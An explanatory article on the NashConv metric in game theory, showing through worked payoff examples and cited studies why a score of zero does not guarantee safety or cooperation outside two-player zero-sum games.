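# Why low NashConv does not certify robustness or cooperativeness in general-sum games

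## What NashConv measures

NashConv measures how close a set of strategies is to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. It is the sum of the most each player could gain from such a change. When two players have directly opposed interests, a low NashConv also means that neither can lose much to any opponent, so many papers call it "exploitability". But in games where both players can gain or both can lose, NashConv can be zero even if the players harm each other or would earn far less with an unfamiliar partner.

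### Games, policies and equilibria

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the resulting payoffs. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, a note from November 1949, Nash gave each player a finite set of pure strategies and assigned every player a definite payment for each combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that can stand for money, points or anything else a player wants, and players prefer higher payoffs.

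A policy is a player's full rule for choosing moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper accompanying a software library of games and learning algorithms, defines it as a function from each state of the game to a probability distribution over actions. A policy may therefore be random, in which case payoffs are averages over the randomness. Game theorists more often call a policy a "strategy". A profile is a list of policies, one for each player.

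The running example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The OpenSpiel paper classifies games by whether the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. In a constant-sum game they do, and in a zero-sum game that number is zero, as in rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A general-sum game has no constraint on the sum. Every game is general-sum by this definition, but the term matters only where the sum varies, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the two payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on what the players do. In a two-player constant-sum game, whatever one player gains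 the other loses, but when the sum can vary, the players may share some interests and clash over others.

A best response is a policy that maximises a player's payoff while the other players' policies stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, because it yields 1 instead of 0 against a defector and 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator. In most games, the best response depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies.

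### The formula

Write π for a profile, uᵢ(π) for the payoff that player i expects from it, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i. Player i's deviation gain is its best-response payoff minus its current payoff:

δᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

NashConv is the sum of these gains over all players:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ δᵢ(π)

A player's deviation gain is never negative, because the player can always keep its current policy. NashConv, the sum of these gains, is therefore zero only when every gain is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

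Suppose one player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, so its deviation gain is 1. The defector gets 5 and would get only 3 by cooperating, so it is playing a best response and its deviation gain is 0. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 1 + 0 = 1. If the cooperator instead chose each move with probability 0.5, its expected payoff against the defector would be 0.5, and both its deviation gain and NashConv would fall to 0.5.

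NashConv adds up what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put. Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, warn against reading this total as the amount the players would gain if they all switched together. In the example, if both players move to best responses, the cooperator starts defecting and the defector carries on as before. The former cooperator gains 1, but the defector drops from 5 to 1, so the pair end up 3 worse off in total. NashConv includes the gain of 1 but not the loss of 4, because each term covers only the player who deviates.

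### From the Nikaido-Isoda function to OpenSpiel

The quantity is much older than its name. Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, introduced a function that compares two profiles, the current one π and an alternative π′:

Ψ(π, π′) = Σᵢ ( uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) )

Each term is the improvement one player would get from adopting its part of the alternative while its rivals stay at π. A poor alternative makes some terms negative. NashConv is the largest value Ψ can take over all alternatives. Goktas and Greenwald (2022) give the argument in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*. With π held fixed, player i's term depends only on player i's alternative, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising each term separately, and the separate maxima are the deviation gains.

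This appealed to mathematicians because it turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimisation problem, in which an algorithm reduces a non-negative function towards zero. Marrinan and colleagues still use it that way for games whose payoffs depend on chance. The labels vary even in this older literature. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) uses the name "Nikaido-Isoda function" for the version with the maximum already taken, which is NashConv written in costs instead of payoffs.

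The name NashConv appears in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which compares ways of training agents by trial and error. One of its test games is Leduc poker, a small version of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The paper describes the sum as a measure already common in poker research and interprets it as a distance from a Nash equilibrium. Two years later, the OpenSpiel paper presented it as a common metric for how fast algorithms converge to equilibrium, which is presumably where the "Conv" comes from. NashConv suits that purpose because a researcher who sees it level off well above zero during training knows that the algorithm has not found an equilibrium.

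### How "exploitability" spread

Lanctot and colleagues (2017) noted that NashConv is called "exploitability" in the two-player setting, but a caption in their paper used the word for both two-player and three-player poker results. The OpenSpiel paper (2019) used the word only for two-player constant-sum games and divided NashConv by the number of players, so its exploitability is the average deviation gain. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) referred to the exploitability of a single player's strategy in two-player zero-sum games.

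Later authors dropped the restriction. Goktas and Greenwald define exploitability as the sum of all players' deviation gains, for any number of players and any payoffs. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) call the standard measure of closeness to equilibrium "exploitability, also known as NashConv", and also define it for games in general. MALib, a library for training agents in groups, mixes the two terms in its code, where the exploitability module imports a function called nash_conv from an OpenSpiel file called exploitability.

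*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses "exploitability" in yet another sense, for the largest single deviation gain in the profile, and calls the sum of the gains "NashD" or the "sum gap". Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors one player always throws rock, while the opponent throws rock half the time and paper half the time. The rock player expects −0.5 and could get 0.5 by throwing paper, a gain of 1. The opponent expects 0.5 and could get 1 by always throwing paper, a gain of 0.5. The largest gain is therefore 1, while the sum is 1.5.

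| Source | Meaning of "exploitability" | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSpiel | Average deviation gain, two-player constant-sum games only | 0.75 |
| Goktas and Greenwald; Martin and Sandholm | Sum of deviation gains, any game | 1.5 |
| Ganzfried | Largest deviation gain, any game | 1 |

All three versions reach zero at the same profiles, so the differences in scale are a minor problem for a reader who checks the definition. The word "exploitability" is more misleading. In ordinary English, the exploitability of a strategy is how much an opponent can take from whoever plays it, and that was once the technical meaning too. Ganzfried notes in a footnote that the term traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Such a game has a value, the payoff that a player can guarantee itself, and the exploitability of a strategy is how far its worst result falls below that value. He then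 extends the term to profiles and to games with more players, and the extended definition can give different numbers. If rock meets scissors, each strategy has a worst result of −1 in a game whose value is 0, so each is exploitable by 1. Yet the player who threw scissors could gain 2 by switching to paper.

### A score for a profile

NashConv is a property of a whole strategy profile, so a single agent has no NashConv of its own. Lanctot and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the quality of a player's strategy depends on what the others play, so nobody can assess it in isolation. For example, a profile containing an agent that always defects scores 1 when its partner cooperates and 0 when its partner also defects. When a researcher reports a score for "an agent", that score depends on a choice of partners, often copies of the agent itself.

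Each player's deviation gain depends on the other player's strategy, so splitting NashConv into these gains does not give a score for each agent. Always cooperating, for example, has a deviation gain of 1 against a defector and 2 against another cooperator. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator receives a payoff of 0 and accounts for all of NashConv, while the defector receives 5 and adds nothing to it. The gains correctly measure how much each player could improve its own payoff, but they are a poor way to judge which player behaved badly.

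### What people hope to learn from it

Someone about to release an agent among strangers also wants to know how badly a hostile partner could hurt it, whether it will do well with partners it has never met, and whether others will be better off for having dealt with it. These are separate properties from NashConv and need their own definitions. They are easy to confuse with it because a low NashConv does limit the possible damage in two-player zero-sum games, and the name suggests that it does so in every game.

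A player's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Game theorists also call it the maximin value, because the player maximises its minimum expected payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees 0. A player who cooperates with probability p guarantees itself only 1 − p, so the security level is 1.

The worst-case loss of a policy is how far its payoff falls below the security level against the worst possible partner. It is 0 for always defecting and 1 for always cooperating. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the traditional exploitability of a strategy, since the security level is the value of the game. Unlike NashConv, it is a property of one policy and does not depend on the agent's actual partner, because the calculation covers every possible partner.

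Robustness is how well a fixed agent's payoff holds up across partners other than the one it trained with, including partners that mean well but have different habits. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag, a game in which an agent earns a point each time it tags the other. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. The average combined score of a pair fell from 30.44 to 20.03 on a small map, a loss of about 34%, and by about 72% on a larger map. They did not report NashConv for these agents, so the result shows that training partners matter, but not that a low NashConv hides the problem. They did, however, introduce a separate measure for it, called joint-policy correlation.

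Their poker results come closer to a direct comparison. Neural fictitious self-play, an existing method, reached a lower NashConv than their proposed methods, but the new methods won more against a fixed set of opponents. They tentatively suggested that the older method was computing a safe equilibrium, while theirs gave up some precision for adaptability. So even in poker, the profile closest to equilibrium need not contain the agents that win the most against a particular set of opponents.

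Cooperativeness is how far an agent's behaviour helps bring about outcomes that are good for all players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 and raises the partner's payoff by 4 if the partner defects. If the partner cooperates, the player loses 2 and raises the partner's payoff by 3. NashConv counts the player's loss as a deviation gain but has no term for the partner's benefit. Worst-case loss does not measure that benefit either, since always defecting has a worst-case loss of zero but holds any partner to a payoff of at most 1.

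## Why the score equals worst-case loss only in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals the sum of the two players' worst-case losses. The proof depends on one player's gain being the other's loss, so it fails when the players share some interests.

### The derivation

Let u be player 1's payoff, so that player 2's payoff is −u. Let v be the value of the game, which is player 1's security level. NashConv is the sum of the two deviation gains:

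NashConv(π) = [ max over π′₁ of u(π′₁, π₂) − u(π₁, π₂) ] + [ max over π′₂ of −u(π₁, π′₂) + u(π₁, π₂) ]

The current payoff u(π₁, π₂) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

NashConv(π) = max over π′₁ of u(π′₁, π₂) + max over π′₂ of −u(π₁, π′₂)

This step requires the players' current payoffs to sum to zero, as they do in a zero-sum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators currently receive 3 each, for a total of 6.

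Player 2's best response makes −u as large as possible, which is the same as making u as small as possible:

NashConv(π) = max over π′₁ of u(π′₁, π₂) − min over π′₂ of u(π₁, π′₂)

This step uses the zero-sum assumption again, because it treats player 2's best response as the policy that minimizes player 1's payoff. In a general-sum game, these can be different policies.

The last step is to subtract v in one place and add it in another:

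NashConv(π) = [ v − min over π′₂ of u(π₁, π′₂) ] + [ max over π′₁ of u(π′₁, π₂) − v ]

The first bracket is player 1's worst-case loss. The second is player 2's worst-case loss only because player 2's security level is −v, which is the third use of the zero-sum assumption. If the two security levels were unrelated, adding and subtracting a single number could not produce both losses.

Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, start from the deviation gains, as this section does, and derive the losses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead define NashConv as the sum of the worst-case losses and then show that v cancels. This makes the score easier to compute, because finding v is generally as hard as solving the game, while the score requires only a best response to each policy. The two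 definitions give the same number in two-player zero-sum games, but they measure different things in other games.

The derivation also works for constant-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to some number k. The security levels then add up to k too. Lanctot and colleagues allow for this in OpenSpiel by subtracting k from the sum of the best-response payoffs.

Since neither player's loss can be negative, neither can exceed the total. If a profile has a NashConv of 0.01, each player's average payoff is at most 0.01 below its security level against any opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc poker agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. It lost an average of only 0.72 a game to a program close to equilibrium, but its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that moves at random. An opponent that knew the agent's policy could therefore win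 about 2.4 a game from it, averaged over the two seats.

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the score measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat, which makes it exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The value of the game is 0, which either player can guarantee by showing heads half the time.

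Suppose the row player shows heads 60% of the time and the column player 50%. The coins match half the time, so both players have an expected payoff of 0. The row player cannot do better, because every policy has an expected payoff of 0 against a column player who shows heads half the time. If the column player always showed tails, they would win 60% of the time and lose 40%, for an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

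| | Row player (60% heads) | Column player (50% heads) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deviation gain** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Worst-case loss** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The 0.2 appears as the column player's deviation gain, even though the column player's policy is perfectly safe and the weak policy is the row player's.

The gain and the loss match in this example because the players currently earn the value of the game. If the column player showed heads 70% of the time, the row player's expected payoff would be 0.08. The deviation gains would then be 0.32 for the row player and 0.28 for the column player, while their worst-case losses would be 0.2 and 0.4. The gains and the losses would each add up to 0.6, but neither gain would equal either loss.

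NashConv therefore measures one player's weakness by how much the other player could gain by deviating. This works only when each player's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose the column player's stakes double, so that it wins or loses 2 while the row player still wins or loses 1. With the original policies, the column player's deviation gain rises to 0.4, but the row player's worst-case loss is still 0.2. Because the players still want opposite things, a score of zero would still mean that both policies were safe, but a positive score would no longer give the correct size of the worst-case loss.

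When the players' interests overlap, a score of zero no longer has that meaning either. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a coordination game in which two players each choose a or b. Both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both always choose a, neither can gain by switching, so NashConv is zero. But a player who always chooses a is guaranteed nothing, while one who picks at random is guaranteed 0.5 on average. Each player's policy therefore has a worst-case loss of 0.5, and the two losses add up to 1.

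### The minimax theorem and interchangeable equilibria

The value v exists because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂) = v

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 responds with whatever hurts player 1 most. On the right, player 2 commits and player 1 responds. The theorem means that who reveals a policy first makes no difference if policies can be random. In matching pennies without randomness, the row player would get −1 if it showed its coin first and 1 if the column player did. With randomness, its expected payoff is 0 in both cases.

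*Lecture 12* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), a set of teaching notes on zero-sum games, proves that equilibrium policies in these games are maximin policies and that every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. At an equilibrium, player 2 cannot raise its payoff by switching policies. In a zero-sum game, this means that player 2 cannot lower player 1's payoff either, so player 1's policy guarantees its equilibrium payoff. No other policy could guarantee player 1 more, because none earns more against player 2's equilibrium policy.

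In every game, an agent's equilibrium payoff is at least its security level, because a maximin policy would secure at least that much and no policy does better than the agent's equilibrium policy against its partner's. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests...*, describe this as a standard reason for preferring equilibrium policies to maximin ones. However, the equilibrium payoff depends on the partner also playing its equilibrium policy. In a general-sum game, a partner that cannot raise its own payoff by deviating may still be able to lower the agent's.

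The zero-sum proof also implies that equilibria are interchangeable. If a game has several, player 1 can take its policy from one and player 2 from another, and the result is still an equilibrium. The players don't need to agree on an equilibrium, because each policy is safe on its own. Any mixture of two maximin policies is also a maximin policy, so *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing programs, concludes that a two-player zero-sum game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

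The coordination game has exactly three Nash equilibria. Both players choose a, for a payoff of 1 each; both choose b, also for 1 each; or both pick between a and b with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 0.5 each. These equilibria are not interchangeable, since a player who chooses a gets nothing if the other chooses b.

In two-player general-sum games, the minimax theorem still holds for each player's payoffs taken separately, but it loses its connection to equilibrium. In the coordination game, for example, 0.5 is both the most a player can guarantee itself and the least to which a hostile partner can hold it. A partner who wants a high payoff has no reason to hold the player to 0.5, so this number does not determine what the players earn at equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* states that the theorem no longer holds outside two-player zero-sum games, but for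 two players the description above is more exact.

### Three-player zero-sum games

The guarantee does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, point out that any two-player general-sum game can become a three-player zero-sum game. All it takes is a dummy third player, who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The prisoner's dilemma then looks like this:

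| Moves | Row player | Column player | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Only the row player defects | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Only the column player defects | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The dummy player has only one action, so its deviation gain is always 0. The other two players have the same choices and payoffs as in the coordination game, so NashConv is the same in both games. A score of zero does not guarantee safety in the coordination game, so it cannot guarantee safety in every three-player zero-sum game.

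In the three-player version, the current payoffs still sum to zero and cancel. The derivation fails at the next step, which requires one player's best response to be the other's worst opponent. This may not hold, because when one player gains by deviating, the loss may fall on the dummy player instead of the other player.

With three active players, two may also be able to hurt the third by deviating together, as MacQueen and Wright illustrate with a constant-sum game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. At one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, the others attack each other, and everyone gets 0. Neither attacker can profit by switching to player 0 on its own, because it would lose whatever it gained to the other attacker. But if both attack player 0 and a successful attack is worth 1, each gains 1 and player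 0 loses 2. NashConv is still zero at this equilibrium because it only measures what each player could gain by deviating alone.

Equilibrium policies can still do well in such games. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one against ten agents from a class project in three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards and one round of betting. They ran matches of 3,000 hands with every seating order. The equilibrium agent finished with the highest total, about 11% ahead of the runner-up. They had chosen an equilibrium that earlier work had singled out as unusually robust, and they noted that the result might not carry over to other games.

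MacQueen and Wright also proved that part of the guarantee still holds when the game is close to a collection of two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair of players, and an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium for every pair. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play, where an agent learns against copies of itself, leads to a part of the multiplayer game with roughly this structure. This may help explain why self-play has worked so well in multiplayer poker.

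### Value and equilibrium as separate concepts

In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) describe a program that learned chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. They say that an equilibrium policy "plays perfect defence" in two-player zero-sum games, since no opponent can expect to beat it. Outside that setting, they call the theoretical guarantee "less meaningful" and say it is unclear how effective equilibrium policies would be.

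Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, questions the common view that equilibrium extends the idea of value to general-sum games. A value is a number that one player can guarantee alone, while an equilibrium describes joint behaviour that no player wants to leave. The standard existence proofs also differ, since the minimax theorem follows from separating convex sets, whereas Nash's theorem requires a fixed-point argument.

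Sorin supports this with a game from Aumann and Maschler:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time and the column player chooses left a third of the time. Their payoffs, 2/3 and 1/2, equal their security levels, but the equilibrium policies do not guarantee those payoffs. If the column player always chose right, the row player would get only 1/2 with its equilibrium policy. By choosing top a third of the time, the row player would get 2/3 whatever the column player did. The column player can guarantee 1/2 by choosing left half the time, while its equilibrium policy guarantees only 1/3.

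| Profile | Payoffs | NashConv | Sum of worst-case losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policies | 2/3, 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Maximin policies | 2/3, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two profiles give the same payoffs, but NashConv ranks the safer one, the maximin profile, as worse. The maximin profile scores 1/2 because each player could exploit the other's cautious strategy. The row player would gain 1/3 by always choosing top, and the column player would gain 1/6 by always choosing left. Neither switch would push the other player below its security level.

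Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote Aumann, who wrote of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". They also cite an experiment by Morgan and Sefton in which people sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes equilibrium. Sorin concludes that no strong argument supports the equilibrium policies if the players meet only once.

### What a score of zero still guarantees

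The best defence of NashConv in general-sum games is that it limits what a partner can earn. At an exact two-player equilibrium, the partner's deviation gain is zero, so no partner playing the same game can earn more than its equilibrium payoff against the frozen agent, meaning an agent whose policy no longer changes. For example, no partner can earn more than 1 against an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

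No partner, even one that has studied the agent closely, can earn more than it does in the evaluated profile by an amount greater than the score. This is useful to someone releasing a bargaining agent, who wants to know that no counterpart can profit from discovering a trick. The bound on the partner's winnings also limits the agent's losses in a zero-sum game, but not in a general-sum game.

The equilibrium payoffs may be poor, as they are when both players defect, or very unequal. Sorin gives an example of the second kind:

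| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Top and right form an equilibrium that pays the row player 10 and the column player nothing. A column player that always chooses right satisfies the guarantee, because its partner cannot get more than 10. Sorin thinks this equilibrium makes little sense if the players know each other's payoffs, because the column player would choose left to push the row player towards bottom, where both get 1. Bottom and left also form an equilibrium, and NashConv is zero at both.

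The guarantee also does not stop a partner from doing harm that brings it no gain. In the same game, the column player could switch from right to left without lowering its own payoff and reduce the row player's payoff from 10 to 0. Other players may accept a lower payoff to harm someone, out of spite or to put a competitor out of business.

The guarantee does not cover an agent that keeps learning. The agent's partner might accept a low payoff for a while to teach it a habit that raises the partner's payoff later. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes a related problem that arises even in two-player zero-sum games. A program that computes a new equilibrium before every move and follows it can still be highly exploitable, because the moves can come from different equilibria and need not form a safe policy together.

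The calculation also assumes that the model contains the partner's real options and payoffs. If a pricing agent trained in a model where rivals could only set prices, its score would not cover a rival that could also buy the agent's supplier. Sometimes the model itself contains too many options to check. Abe and Kaneko estimate exploitability from records of past play, searching only a set of policies chosen in advance. If the best response lies outside that set, the estimate may be too low.

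Finally, a partner may have learned a different equilibrium of the same game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that when players play policies from different equilibria, both can earn less than their security levels. The guarantee still holds, since the partner earns no more than its equilibrium payoff, but it does not prevent the agent from doing just as badly.

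## Mutual defection and other bad outcomes that score zero

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, outcomes with better NashConv scores have lower total payoffs, so mutual defection gets a perfect score of zero and mutual cooperation gets the worst score.

| Outcome | Deviation gains | NashConv | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One defects | 1, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 6 |

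Mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 4 because each player could gain 2 by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3. Mutual defection is worse for both players, since each gets 1 instead of 3. This comparison holds even if a point isn't worth the same to both players, which adding up their payoffs would assume.

Similar results hold for random policies. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, then:

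NashConv = p + q + 2pq

Total payoff = 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq

When one player cooperates more often and the other's policy stays the same, both NashConv and the players' total payoff rise. If both players cooperate half the time, NashConv is 1.5 and the total payoff is 4.5. If both cooperate a tenth of the time, NashConv is 0.22 and the total payoff is 2.58. NashConv reaches zero only when neither player ever cooperates, so an algorithm that successfully minimises it in this game produces two players who always defect.

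Those defectors are safe, however, because always defecting guarantees each of them its security level. The prisoner's dilemma therefore shows that a low score does not imply cooperativeness, but it is not evidence that low-scoring policies lack robustness.

### The assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma may seem an unfair test, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium and no search for equilibria could end in cooperation. In the assurance game, a version of the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium too. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs:

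| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player's best response is to match the partner. Both matched outcomes therefore have a NashConv of 0, although mutual cooperation gives each player three times as much as mutual defection. A third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates half the time, gives each player 1.5 and also scores 0. The mismatched outcomes score 2 because either player could gain 1 by switching.

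Littman and Stone paired Q-learners, programs that estimate the value of each action from experience and usually choose the one with the higher estimate. Over 100 runs, the learners averaged a payoff of 1.431 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.760. The spread is large because some pairs settled on cooperation and others on defection.

The learners kept choosing moves at random a tenth of the time, so a pair that had settled on cooperation would average about 2.8 each, and a pair that had settled on defection about 1.0. If every pair settled on one or the other, the reported figures fit about 24 runs ending in cooperation and 76 in defection. Littman and Stone write that the learners had no particular bias towards either outcome, but this calculation suggests they reached defection about three times as often as cooperation. Without the random moves, both kinds of pair would have a NashConv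 of zero.

### Repeated games and the folk theorem

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did before. This creates many more equilibria, because a player can threaten to punish a partner who departs from an expected pattern.

As Sorin states the folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game are the feasible payoffs that are also individually rational. Feasible payoffs are averages that the players could reach by mixing outcomes. With two players, individually rational payoffs give each player at least its security level.

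The threat of being held to their security levels forever can keep players to any pattern of play that gives both of them more than those levels. Departing from the pattern may raise a player's payoff in one round, but the punishment lowers it in every later round. A player who cares enough about the future will therefore stick to the pattern.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players can reach an equilibrium in which both average 3, but also one in which one player averages barely more than 1 and the other almost 4.33. Suppose the row player always cooperates, while the column player alternates between cooperating and defecting. If either player deviates, both defect forever. The row player gets 3 and 0 in turn, averaging 1.5, while the column player gets 3 and 5, averaging 4.

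Whether the row player accepts this depends on its patience. Let a payoff one round later be worth 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now. The row player's temptation is greatest when the column player is about to cooperate, since defecting then brings 5 instead of 3:

Follow the pattern: 3 + 0 + 3 × 0.9² + 0 + 3 × 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 15.8

Defect: 5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 14

When the column player is about to defect, following the pattern is worth 14.2 to the row player and defecting is worth 10. When the column player is due to cooperate, following the pattern is worth 39.5 to it, compared with 14 for defecting early. Neither player can gain by deviating, so NashConv is zero. This holds whenever next round's payoffs are worth at least about 0.843 times as much as this round's.

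The threat is credible, because once both players defect for ever, neither can gain by cooperating alone. With patient players, the same threat also supports steady cooperation:

| Pattern in the repeated game | Average payoffs | Total | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One cooperates, the other alternates, under threat | 1.5, 4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Both cooperate, under threat | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |

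The lopsided pattern has almost the highest total payoff, so a researcher who checked only the score and the total could miss how badly the row player does. Two players who cooperate unconditionally also get 3 each, but their score is positive because either could gain by defecting in every round without being punished. In repeated games, the score therefore depends on how the players would respond to a deviation, even if none happens.

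### Agents that learn to defect

The folk theorem describes which outcomes can be equilibria, but not which ones learning algorithms will find. In several recent experiments, agents trained to maximise their own payoffs ended up defecting.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as here. They called the actions A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Models from several developers at first earned more than they would from mutual defection, but drifted towards it as they trained against themselves. In another game, where the models sent messages before dividing coins, they learned to report honestly how much they valued the coins and then claim all of them.

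Piche and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment, a training method that encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent's own recent results have been good and to do the opposite when they have been bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 per round, compared with 1.0 without the method's added term.

NashConv would rank these results in the wrong order. Two agents that always defect have a NashConv of zero in the ten-round game. The other agents could average 2.96 only if they usually cooperated even in the last round, where either could have gained by defecting without later punishment, so their NashConv is above zero.

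*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. When PPO agents trained against each other, their total payoff per round was 2 out of a possible 6 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and 4 out of 8 in a repeated stag hunt. But the total in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 5.99 when a PPO agent learned alongside an agent that cooperated by default and punished defection for a limited time.

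In the same experiments, learners did well in the traveller's dilemma by not playing the equilibrium. In this game, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, for a total of 4. The PPO agents averaged a total of 14 per round. Learning therefore does not always lead to the worst equilibrium, but an evaluator using the NashConv of the single-round game would count these agents' success as an error.

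In Weng and Lee (2026), *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 900 agents sharing one neural network played the prisoner's dilemma with their four nearest neighbours on a grid. More random exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards, and the agents settled into stable patterns of frequent defection. Dividing the agents among ten separate networks reduced the problem, so incentives were only part of the cause. Even so, the result shows that stable behaviour does not necessarily mean training succeeded.

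### Choosing a better equilibrium

A defender of NashConv can reply that many of these cases are failures of equilibrium selection, the choice among several equilibria. NashConv was designed to measure how close a profile is to an equilibrium, and researchers can use other criteria to choose a good one.

Two common criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player prefers it to all the others. In a symmetric two-action game, an equilibrium in which both players choose the same action is risk-dominant if that action is the better choice against a partner who picks each action with equal probability.

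Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant in the assurance game, but neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is risk-dominant, because both actions average 1.5 against a partner who chooses uniformly at random. If a lone defector received 2.5 instead of 2, defecting would average 1.75 and mutual defection would become risk-dominant. Mutual cooperation would remain payoff-dominant, and both outcomes would still have a NashConv of zero. Littman and Stone note that raising the lone defector's payoff makes it harder for Q-learners to find cooperation.

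Whether learners settle on a safe equilibrium or a high-payoff one can depend on how they treat risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, in a class of coordination games, sufficiently risk-seeking populations favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the long run, while sufficiently risk-averse ones favour the equilibrium whose action has the better worst case.

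Selecting a more cooperative equilibrium can make agents less robust, as an experiment in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) illustrates. In a stag hunt played over many steps, the less risk-averse agents coordinated on the high-reward outcome and earned a combined return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse agents earned about 20. But when the partner's behaviour became noisier, the most risk-averse agents kept most of their return and the others lost much of theirs.

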